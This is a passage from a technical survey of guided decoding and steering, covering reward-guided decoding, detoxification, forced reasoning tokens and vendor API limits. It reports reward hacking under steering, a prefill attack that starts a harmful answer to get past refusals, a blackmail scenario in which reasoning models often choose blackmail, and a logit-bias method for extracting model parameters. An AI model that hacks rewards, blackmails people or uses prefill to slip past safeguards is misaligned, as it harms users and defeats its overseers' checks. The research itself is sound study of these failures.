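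A second experiment suggests that it isn't enough for a guide to be accurate on average. The researchers generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used a guide that was correct except on the top 5%, where it gave better summaries lower scores. With 50 summaries to choose from, there is a 92% chance that at least one is in that top 5%. From about 50 summaries on, a more cautious selection rule did about 10% better than best-of-N.

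That rule, soft best-of-N, draws N drafts and chooses one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A low λ makes all drafts almost equally likely to be chosen, while a high λ approaches ordinary best-of-N. To set λ or N, Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, which finds the value at which further optimisation stops improving true quality. It works only if there is a single such value, and it needs some true scores for a one-time calibration. These could come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. A resisted constraint also requires a large calibration set, because valid drafts are rare. If p is 0.001, someone has to judge 1,000 drafts on average to find a valid one.

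### Over-steering and reward hacking

Steering each token can fail in two ways that need different checks. In over-steering, the guide has so much weight that the text degenerates and even the guide's own score falls. Khanov and colleagues saw this when they raised the reward weight in ARGS too far. A deployer can detect over-steering by watching the score. Reward hacking is harder to notice because the score keeps improving.

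Wang, Lin and colleagues observed reward hacking with ARGS on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight chat model. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts at reward weights from 0.5 to 2 and had GPT-4 compare 300 of the answers with unsteered ones. They saw no sign of hacking at a weight of 0.5. At higher weights the average reward rose, but GPT-4 rated the unsteered answer better in more than 60% of cases.

The researchers then capped the reward that any token could earn. Caps of 5 and 2 both lowered the average reward, but at the larger weights, GPT-4 judged the answers better than those from uncapped ARGS. With a cap of 2, there was no reward hacking even at the highest weight.

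Capping works by limiting how far the guide can move the model, so it also limits how much resistance the guide can overcome. If scores run from 0 to 2 and the weight is 2, steering can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55. In the JSON example, "The" is 980 times as likely as the brace, so this steering could not put the brace ahead. Raising the cap to 5 would allow a factor of about 22,000, which is enough to put the brace ahead but also enough to cause serious mistakes.

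A cap also erases differences among good answers, because everything above it gets the same reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore propose a threshold that depends on the prompt. The reward rises smoothly from almost nothing for answers well below the threshold to nearly the maximum for answers well above it. They prove that the best threshold equals the average value of the answers the steered model ends up giving. The table shows the guide's average scores for answers to Reddit questions. Controlled decoding uses a network that predicts the final reward from unfinished text.

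| Method | No steering | Original reward | Capped reward | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.29 | 3.40 |
| Controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 3.37 |

Capping removed almost all of the gain from controlled decoding, while the threshold increased it. GPT-4 also rated answers produced with the threshold at least as good as those from the original reward in 59% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. These percentages include ties, so two equally good methods would both score above 50%.

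None of these tests involved strong resistance from the underlying model. The controlled decoding program estimates its threshold from ten unsteered answers to each prompt. If only one in 1,000 unsteered answers is valid (p = 0.001), there is a 99% chance that all ten are invalid, and the threshold would then separate better invalid answers from worse ones.

### Two further remedies

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, adjust the influence of the language model as well as that of the guide:

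steered probability ∝ (model's probability)^α × exp(β × reward)

Lowering α below 1, called tempering, flattens the model's preferences, and β sets how strongly the guide shifts them. An α of 0.5 would reduce a preference of 980 to 1 to about 31 to 1. β can be negative for a guide that is wrong so often that its low scores are a good sign.

They fitted both values on 200 questions with known answers and tested them on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 63% correctly on its own. The guide was artificial, so the researchers could set how often it was right. The fitted combination generally did better than either the model or the guide alone. When the guide was right less than 40% of the time, a negative β turned its errors into useful evidence.

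The method can also combine the scores of several models, using fitted weights. With four small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score raised Gemma-3-1B's accuracy from 44% to 63%. The best version of best-of-N reached 59%. Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, improved only from 82% to 84%, no more than with best-of-N.

In the picture questions, the program could calculate the formula exactly because the only possible answers were the letters A to E. For longer texts, it has to draw drafts from the model and reweight them, so tempering can't help if none of the drafts is valid. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only small models on a narrow range of tasks and did not test safety or toxicity.

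*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* instead tries to produce candidates that the model would rarely generate. Its method, GGRO, monitors the entropy of the next-token distribution. When entropy is high, meaning the model is uncertain, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient to find a token likely to raise the reward, inserts it and lets the model continue. It repeats this several times and keeps the continuation with the highest reward.

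Best-of-N showed clear reward hacking on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. As N rose from 2 to 48, the reward kept increasing while accuracy peaked and then fell. GGRO's accuracy kept improving over a similar range of computing time, and its reward levelled off. However, GGRO compared fewer than ten candidates at each point, so part of its resistance to reward hacking may come from searching less.

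*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also reports a safety test with real resistance. The attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model has to continue from there. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Model | No steering | Best of 64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 54% | 34% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 68% | 66% | 59% |

Without the gradient, 38% of attacks on the 8B model succeeded under the same procedure, so the inserted tokens had a larger effect than reranking could. The gain on the 3B model was small, perhaps because its reward model was also weaker.

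GGRO needs access to the reward model's gradients, and it may miss strong resistance because it intervenes only when the language model's entropy is above a threshold. That threshold was about 1.5 in the main safety tests. If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.98, its entropy is below 0.4 however it spreads the remaining 2%, so GGRO would not intervene. Lowering the threshold makes it intervene more often, but still only where the model is uncertain.

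### When the measurement shares the guide's mistakes

Hacking can go unnoticed if the classifier that scores the results resembles the guide. The DExperts test had this weakness because the experts and the scoring classifier were trained on the same film reviews. However, human raters broadly confirmed the ranking of the methods.

Using a different reward model for the final scores helps, but the choice of model matters. Wang, Lin and colleagues had three reward models rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and a Skywork model based on Qwen disagreed on 40% of answer pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. These two models chose the same best answer only 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. UltraRM agreed more often with a Skywork model based on Llama, choosing the same best answer 36% of the time. Best-of-N returns only the top answer, so its output can depend heavily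 on which reputable reward model the deployer picks.

Human ratings give a more independent check. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They applied several methods to a 1.4-billion-parameter model, including PPLM and a filter that drew up to four drafts, stopping when one passed. The filter used a different classifier from the one that measured the results. They also trained versions of the model on data with toxic documents removed.

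By the automatic measure, the methods worked extremely well. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations counted as toxic:

| Method | Nontoxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Filter | 5% | 31% |
| PPLM and filter | 3% | 23% |
| PPLM, filter and strictest data cleaning | 1% | 8% |

Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity on average. But after the strongest interventions, they judged that most of the continuations the Perspective API classifier rated as likely to be toxic were not toxic. As real toxicity becomes rarer, false positives make up more of the flagged text, so further steering against the score mainly removes harmless text.

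The harmless text that remained was a skewed sample. With the strictest data cleaning, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) explains the likely cause. In the data used to train toxicity classifiers, the toxic label often coincides with African-American English or mentions of minorities, so methods that rely on this data, including steering during decoding, push the model away from both. The paper also found that detoxified models became worse at understanding and continuing text in African-American English.

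Welbl and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models trained on cleaned data, which lost more of their ability to predict tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English. The automatic scores also exaggerated the difference in toxicity between the dialects. By those scores, the strictest of these models produced at least one toxic continuation for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity after both, though they judged only 100 samples for each.

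For the filter, the usual test of a language model's ability showed almost no harm to any group. Welbl and colleagues prove that this result means little. The test measures loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token of a real text. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss by more than

log(1/ε) / number of tokens

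A filter that discarded 99% of the texts the model would have written about women could therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text about a woman by at most 0.046 per token. This increase would be barely visible next to the standard model's loss of about 2.4.

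## Experiments on whether a model returns to its own course after being pushed

Most tests of guided decoding score short outputs. The DExperts continuations had at most 20 tokens, the texts that had to contain "amazing" at most 30, and the texts without a given letter at most 200. A chat model may write thousands of tokens, so its text has far more room to drift back to what the model would have written without steering. The experiments below offer several kinds of evidence on whether this happens, but none measures it directly for steered logits.

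### Answers that run past their end

Sometimes the model's own course was right, and the guide prevents a return to it. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* tested this with three models specialised in mathematics, programming and medicine. General chat models served as guides, because specialised training tends to weaken a model's safety training. The researchers counted the outputs in which an end token appeared but the text continued. Across the pairs of models, the rate ranged from 0% to 99%. The table shows the results for the mathematics model, Mathstral-7B, on GSM8K:

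| Guide | Same family? | Continued past an end token | Correct answer present, but not last | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 11.5% | 79.0% |
| Ministral-8B | Yes | 23.7% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 99.1% | 16.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | No | 99.4% | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 99.2% | 61.3% | 27.7% |

With Qwen3 as the guide, accuracy fell by 51 points, while the share of outputs with the correct answer somewhere other than the end rose by 50 points. Text after the correct answer therefore seems to account for nearly all of the loss. The count is slightly too high, since the correct number can appear in a calculation by chance, and 11.5% of the unguided outputs also contained it somewhere other than the end.

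The Llama and Gemma guides also pushed almost every output past its end, but accuracy fell by only about 3 points, presumably because the extra text seldom introduced a different number. A deployer could score the first answer instead of the last, but *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* points out that each subject would need its own rule for finding the first answer.

### Steering only at uncertain steps

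An obvious remedy is to consult the guide only where the model is unsure, but the method in this test already did so. BlendIn, which *To Intervene or Not* (2026) describes, leaves a step alone if the model gives its most likely token a probability of at least 0.4. Otherwise it computes

blended probability = α × guide's probability + (1 − α) × model's probability

and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose the model gives the end token 0.35 and "Let" 0.30, while the guide gives them 0.05 and 0.60. With α = 0.5, the blend is 0.20 for the end token and 0.45 for "Let", so the answer continues.

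Under this rule, an end token with a probability of 0.9 should be safe, which makes the rates near 99% surprising. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* attributes them to the guides' tendency to keep writing. But three unrelated guides produced almost the same rate, so mismatched end markers between model families may also have contributed.

Like GGRO, BlendIn misses steps where the model is confident and wrong, such as "The" in the JSON example. Specialised models can be just as confident when they write something harmful, such as working malware. Raising the threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would expose more endings to the guide. In the programming test, the model wrote insecure code for 18% of tasks both with and without BlendIn.

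The paper's alternative, CREST, shifts the model's internal activations instead of editing token probabilities. When a short trial output looks unsafe, CREST steers the model for 50 tokens and then lets it continue on its own. The insecure share fell to 14%, about 14 fewer of the 351 tasks. With only 5 steered tokens it was 17%, so a very short push may wear off, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Changes to decoding can also override a model's trained refusals, so the technique is not inherently protective.

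### Reasoning that may not stop

A reasoning model writes out its working, then a marker that ends the thinking, and then its answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples, then used a program that blocked the marker whenever the model was about to produce it and could add a word such as "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it counted again and found three.

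The table shows accuracy when the program blocked the marker twice. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Block, add nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Block, add "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Block, add "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
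| Block, add "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Blocking alone was slightly harmful, but adding a word that suggested how to continue removed most of the harm. The anti-expert-only version of DExperts had a similar weakness. More frequent blocking raised the AIME score to 57%, which is two more problems solved than without intervention. The gains levelled off after six blocks, and blocking too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

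*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examines what models write after the forced word. Wu again used AIME 2024, adding "Wait" to finished responses from four other models and having the models continue, twice per problem. The last two columns compare the response after the second "Wait" with the one after the first.

| Model | Accuracy at first | After two "Waits" | Same answer | Same response, word for word |
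|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 15.6% | 87.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 18.9% | 82.0% | 1.1% |

Many responses opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the earlier solution. The forced word changed the next sentence but usually not the answer. After the fourth "Wait", the s1 model's score fluctuated because its answer to one problem kept switching back and forth. A higher temperature reduced verbatim repetition but lowered most models' accuracy.

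*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a special token trained to extend the model's reasoning. The new token improved accuracy further where "Wait" already helped, but not significantly where it didn't.

Pushing a model in the other direction, towards an early answer, meets the same difficulty. Wu found no reliable way to make R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stop early, because it kept reasoning after being told to answer directly.

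### Banned words of hesitation

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" unprompted before they check their work. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned these words, along with others such as "but", "however", "maybe" and "check". Their method, NoWait, gives every token containing a listed word a large negative logit, apart from accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh". The table shows results on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs:

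| Model | Accuracy | With the ban | Average tokens | With the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

With only 30 problems, the differences in accuracy mean little, but the outputs clearly became shorter. The models also continued to check their work, using words that were not banned. In one example, Qwen3-32B discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

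The ban harmed smaller Qwen3 models more, and their scores on AIME 2025 fell by more than 12 points. These models had learned to reason by imitating the outputs of stronger ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they depend more on the exact form of the reasoning they learned.

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) show when a model still checks its work after being made to start a sentence differently. At the start of a sentence in which the model reconsidered its work, they forced each of the eight most likely first words in turn and let the model continue. Where the model was only confirming a correct step, different words led to different behaviour, and some moved the solution forward. At other points, all eight words led to more checking. In one case, the model replaced "Wait, let me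 double-check" with a longer sentence about going through the problem again to rule out a mistake.

The researchers therefore banned "Wait" only where the model gave it a low probability. This shortened outputs by 8% to 19%, depending on the model, with almost no loss of accuracy. The rule is useful for saving tokens, but the result is discouraging for a deployer who wants to stop a behaviour, because banning a word changed the model's course mainly where the model had no strong preference to begin with.

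### Text inserted into the reasoning

A passage affects later tokens in the same way whether a mask forced it or a researcher pasted it in, so experiments with inserted text show what can happen once a mask is no longer applied.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disturbed the reasoning of nine open-weight models on problems that all of them could solve. They inserted a false fact, a wrong step, a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters, among other things, and had each model continue eight times. Most models nearly always recovered. Even after up to five wrong steps, with reasoning in between, the two strongest stayed above 99%.

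Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. One model, given a passage about slavery in the middle of a problem about two-digit numbers, wrote "Wait, hold on" and went back to the numbers. The share of doubtful sentences rose immediately after the insertion and returned to its normal level of about 15% within roughly five sentences. However, QwQ-32B wrote 167% more after the Wikipedia text than in its original reasoning.

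Only the change of style had a lasting effect. When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, keeping its meaning, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 8% and stayed low. Accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other intervention. For four of five models, paraphrasing just the first tenth of the reasoning shortened it by about 60%. Models seem to correct changes that contradict the task, but changes that fit the text can persist. Guided decoding would then maintain a tone more easily than a wrong or irrelevant claim, though the study covered only reasoning problems with definite answers.

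The position of the inserted thought also matters. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) places an unhelpful thought before the model has written any reasoning of its own. Von Recum and colleagues note that models struggle to recover when the thought comes this early.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions instead of calculations, using a scenario in which reasoning models often choose to blackmail someone. The researchers inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by raising ethical concerns. In 65% of cases the plan in the nearby text changed, but the final rate of blackmail barely did. The researchers then had the model generate alternative sentences at the same point and kept those with the desired meaning. These changed the nearby plan about as often, in 67% of cases, but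 affected the decision much more and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

This favours methods that choose among a model's own continuations over methods that insert words into its text, provided that the model generates at least one suitable continuation.

### Self-correction while the steering continues

In all the experiments with inserted text, the push ended before the model recovered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) instead pushed at every token, adding an unrelated concept to the models' internal activations while the models explained everyday and technical subjects. They set the strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

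When steered, Llama-3.3-70B openly started again in 7.4% of its responses, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better. In one case, the researchers steered it towards body positions while it was explaining probability. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sound explanation. Four smaller models corrected themselves successfully in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. A prompt telling the 70B model to get back on track if it went off topic raised its rate of successful corrections to 14.8%.

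McKenzie and colleagues steered activations and did not test logit steering, so their results are only suggestive for guided decoding. Changing the activations alters the computation that produces the logits, whereas changing the logits leaves that computation untouched.

In one of their controls, which is closer to a forced opening, the unsteered model was given the beginning of an off-topic response and continued from there. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text in the response was therefore sometimes enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering made corrections rarer and less successful.

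These percentages count only explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right". A model may also drift back without such a statement, which is hard to score. McKenzie and colleagues tried an automatic judge for gradual shifts, but the samples it scored highest averaged 8.2 from the judge and only 3.3 from human raters.

### Recovery over long outputs

None of these studies reports a recovery rate for long outputs under logit steering. A direct test would steer the first 50 or 500 tokens, remove the guide, and record how quickly the model's probability of breaking the constraint returns to its usual level. Repeating the test with constraints that the model is more or less likely to satisfy without guidance would show whether it returns faster when it resists more strongly. The test would also need a comparison group of outputs steered throughout. Continuous steering might prevent the return,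 but a guide's errors also accumulate with length, and the existing experiments don't show which effect is larger after several thousand tokens.

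## Deployed systems and deployers without access to the weights

Nearly all the experiments in the earlier sections used open-weight models, whose users can access every logit. A company that builds a product on GPT-6 or Claude works through the vendor's API, which takes in text and returns text. How much the company can enforce depends on what else the vendor lets it see or set.

| Access | Methods it permits | Main limit |
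|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompting, rejection sampling, best-of-N, a free draft that a second model reformats | About 1/p calls for each valid answer |
| Log probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Measuring resistance at one token; steering among the listed tokens, if the API can continue a partial answer | Tokens off the list are out of reach |
| Logit bias | Banning or promoting fixed tokens | The same bias applies at every step |
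| Answer opening written by the deployer | Exact enforcement of that opening | No control after it |
| Format enforced by the vendor | A hard mask | Only rules that the vendor's system accepts |
| All logits | Every decoding method in the earlier sections | Requires an open-weight model |

A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. At each step, it differs from the logit by a constant that is the same for every token, so the steering formulas work with either.

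To steer every token, a program must also choose each token itself, add it to the answer and have the model continue from there. If an API reports log probabilities but starts a fresh answer with each call, a deployer can use it to measure resistance but not to overcome it. One call might show, for example, that the opening brace has a probability of 0.1%, which would take thousands of drafts to estimate by sampling. A deployer who sees only text and finds no valid answer among 600 drafts can conclude only that p, the chance that a draft is valid, is probably below 0.005.

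### Steering GPT-3 through its 100 likeliest tokens

OpenAI's early API could continue any text and returned the log probabilities of the 100 most likely next tokens. Liu and colleagues used it to apply DExperts to Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model OpenAI sold. Their program adjusted the probabilities of those 100 tokens and sampled only from them.

Steering with DExperts reduced the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples from 51.5% to 11.1%. The average of each prompt's highest toxicity score fell from 0.525 to 0.293. These results are about as good as those for GPT-2, where every logit was available, so lacking the logits for some tokens made little difference.

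But the constraint was mild, so the guide mainly had to lower a few listed tokens.

Raising a resisted token is harder, because it may not be on the vendor's list. A list of the k likeliest tokens is guaranteed to include a token only if its probability is above 1/k, which is 1% for a list of 100 and 5% for a list of 20. Rarer tokens may appear, depending on how the model spreads its probability. In the JSON example, the brace would narrowly make it onto a list of 20, because at most 19 tokens can be likelier. If the brace had a probability of one in a million, it could be missing even from a list of 100, and then steering could not produce it at any strength. A deployer with all the logits can relax the trimming that DExperts applies for fluency, but an API customer can't extend the vendor's list.

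### How logit bias revealed the hidden tokens

Until 2024, OpenAI's customers could get round this limit by setting a large bias on a hidden token. The API reported log probabilities after applying the bias, so the token could then appear on the list. With a bias of 10, the brace rises to 96% and "The" falls to 4%, so the brace's log probability is 3.1 higher. Subtracting the bias from 3.1 gives −6.9, the original gap between their logits. By repeating this a few tokens at a time, a customer could recover the logits of the whole vocabulary.

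The trick also revealed details of the model. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its internal summary of the text so far, a list of d numbers, by a fixed matrix with one row for each token. Each set of logits may contain 100,000 numbers, but only d of them can vary independently. Someone who collects the logits for more than d different prompts can therefore work out d and recover the matrix up to an unknown linear transformation.

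In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent less than $20 doing this for OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models. They found that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs in response, which made the attack harder but also hindered deployers who wanted to read or steer resisted tokens.

### What the vendors offer in late 2026

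Customers of the strongest closed models now have less access to probabilities than GPT-3's customers had in 2021. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without log probabilities or custom temperature and top-p settings, according to its *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove these settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, so their customers have to choose between reasoning and log probabilities. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning.

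Support for logit bias is less certain. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still includes it, but states that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. A third-party reference, *OpenAI Chat Completions*, lists it among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. A deployer should test logit bias on the exact model before depending on it.

The table compares the GPT-6 models with Claude Fable 5.2, whose settings appear in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

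| Feature | GPT-6 models | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Only with reasoning off | Not among the listed settings |
| Logit bias | Varies by model | Not among the listed settings |
| Temperature and top-p | Only with reasoning off | Customers should omit them |
| Opening written by the customer | No such setting listed | Returns an error |
| Format enforcement | Yes | Yes, unless the customer manages its own encryption keys |

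Google has also restricted access to log probabilities. It published a guide to them, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, and its older Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether their absence from those two models was a bug and was told that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. The exchange predates Gemini 4. The request format that Google Cloud documents still has fields for log probabilities, as well as for the type of output and the number of candidate answers, but the presence of a field doesn't prove that a given model supports it.

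Neither OpenAI's changelog nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason, but the 2024 attack is a likely one. Vendors may also want to protect the hidden reasoning of their newer models, since detailed probabilities would make it easier to train a copy.

The main feature Anthropic has withdrawn is prefill, which let a customer write the beginning of Claude's answer. Anthropic's older page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called it a "powerful technique" for enforcing formats such as JSON. Prefill could enforce a fixed opening exactly, such as the JSON brace. It has returned an error since the Claude 4.6 models, and Anthropic now recommends instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets out the model's task before the conversation starts. The migration guide doesn't explain the change, but prefill can also help an attacker get past a refusal, as in the safety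 test of GGRO.

These changes also affect methods that need only text. Newer OpenAI models reject the setting for requesting several answers at once, so best-of-N takes N separate calls. A deployer who can't set the temperature can make the answers more varied only by changing the prompt.

### Formats that the vendor enforces

Vendors still offer one strong form of guided decoding, a hard mask that they run themselves. The customer supplies a schema listing the fields an answer must contain and their types. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes how the system compiles the schema into a grammar and restricts Claude to tokens the grammar allows. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documents a similar feature.

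The mask doesn't cover Claude's thinking, so the model can work out its answer before the grammar applies. This resembles the draft-then-mask arrangement that helped small models in the earlier experiments. The accuracy losses measured in those experiments may therefore be smaller in current products, but neither vendor's documentation gives figures.

Both companies also use instructions to reduce resistance. Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the required format. JSON mode, an older OpenAI feature that enforces valid JSON without a particular schema, illustrates why instructions help. OpenAI warns that without an instruction to produce JSON, the model may output whitespace until it reaches the token limit. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its parts, so the mask permits it at every step. If the model has given nearly all its probability to ordinary prose,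 a space or line break may be the most likely token that the mask allows. OpenAI's API therefore returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the request.

Some answers still fall outside the schema:

- **Refusals.** If Claude declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal overrides the schema, and Anthropic still charges for the tokens. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field so that the customer's program can detect them.
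- **Truncation.** An answer that reaches the token limit may be incomplete and therefore invalid.
- **Content filters.** OpenAI's filter can stop an answer partway through.
- **Capital letters.** Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema permits only "Conversation topic 3". Anthropic reports no error in this case and advises customers to ignore capitalisation when comparing values.

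The exception for refusals matters most here because both vendors chose to let refusals override the mask. A customer therefore can't use a schema to force an answer that the model would refuse on safety grounds. The model can also put an apology or an evasive reply in a free-text field, and the result would still be valid JSON.

The opposite problem arises when the model has no good answer but must fill in the fields anyway. Suppose a schema requires a name and a date, and a user pastes in a recipe. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values. It recommends telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence when the input doesn't fit. A schema can also let a field be null. Both remedies let the model indicate that it has no answer, which is often better than forcing it harder towards a bad one.

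The vendors also limit which rules a schema can express. An OpenAI schema can require a temperature between −130 and 130, while Anthropic doesn't support numerical ranges. Anthropic also rejects schemas that refer to themselves, which rules out structures with unlimited nesting, and allows at most 24 optional fields because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar. OpenAI lets customers restrict a text field with a regular expression, a pattern that the text must match. In principle, a pattern could ban the letter e, but it would act as an ordinary mask, which led to misspelt words in the earlier experiment with banned vowels.

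The order of the fields can affect the answer. OpenAI produces them in the order of the schema, and its example for a mathematics tutor puts the steps before the final answer. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones. If the answer is required and the explanation is optional, Claude writes the answer first, so the explanation can't help it reach that answer. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

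### The cost of one accepted answer

For constraints that no schema can express, rejection sampling still works with any API. At p = 0.005, it takes 200 calls on average to get one valid answer. The table shows the cost at OpenAI's and Anthropic's list prices, for a 1,000-token prompt and 1,500 tokens of output, including reasoning.

| Model | One call | 200 calls (p = 0.005) | 2 calls (p = 0.5) |
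|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.8 cents | $13.60 | 14 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.4 cents | $6.80 | 7 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 cents | $3.40 | 3 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.09 cents | 17 cents | 0.2 cents |

Nearly $14 may be acceptable for one important document, but not for each reply in a chat. An unlucky run can cost three times as much. Sending the calls in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the cost.

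Discounts make little difference. Vendors charge less for a prompt they have recently processed, but most of the cost here comes from output, so this would save only about 11% with Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI also charges 40% less for some models, including Luna, if the customer can wait up to eight hours for the result.

A cheaper model can make rejection affordable. With these numbers, 200 drafts from Luna cost less than three from Fable 5.2. But p can differ between models, and Luna's valid answers may be worse, so a deployer would have to measure both p and answer quality.

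The figure of 200 calls is for a perfect checker. If the checker instead passes 95% of valid answers and 1% of invalid ones, the program accepts an answer after 68 calls on average, but only 32% of the accepted answers are valid. Each valid one takes about 211 calls. For 95% of the accepted answers to be valid, the checker could pass no more than about one in 4,000 invalid answers.

### How far instructions go

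The difference between the last two columns of the table comes from p, and the easiest way to raise p is usually to prompt the model for the desired output. Any decoding method therefore has to be compared with ordinary prompting.

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, made this comparison on instruction-tuned models. They compiled a benchmark of 17 controlled-writing tasks and used some of them to test nine methods and baselines. To their surprise, prompting beat the specialised control methods on most datasets and tasks. Prompting matched human performance on most stylistic tasks but fell short on structural ones.

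The result makes sense because researchers designed most earlier steering methods for models that only continue text. Such a model treats "write something cheerful" as text to continue, whereas an instruction-tuned model is likely to follow the instruction. The comparison with human writers also fits what vendors offer, since they leave style largely to prompts and enforce structure with a token mask.

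Prompting wins on most tasks, but it can still fail where the model resists. In the tests by Reddy and colleagues, instructions alone almost never worked for the strict logic notation, but a mask helped considerably. Prompting can also make the results less varied, as it did in the GUARD experiments.

Better models generally follow instructions more reliably, but not in every respect. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as stronger at following instructions than its predecessors, yet it publishes a prompt with an instruction to avoid stock words such as "delve", which suggests that the model still uses them by default. The backtracking sampler of Paech and colleagues could enforce this kind of constraint absolutely, but it needs access to each token as the model writes.

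A newer model can resist an instruction that an older one usually obeys. Claude Fable 5.1 usually obeys an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests, the same instruction did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Anthropic advises customers to delete such instructions and lower the effort setting, which is outside the prompt. Otherwise, thinking can use up a small token limit before Claude has written any of its answer.

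### Blocking an answer and changing it

Many deployed safety systems only block requests or answers, whereas a guide changes which answer the model writes. The difference matters most when p, the probability that a draft is valid, is small. At p = 0.005, a perfect filter that checks one draft would stop every invalid answer, but the user would get no answer 99.5% of the time. If the program draws a new draft after each failure, the filter becomes the checker in rejection sampling, and the number of model calls rises to an average of 200.

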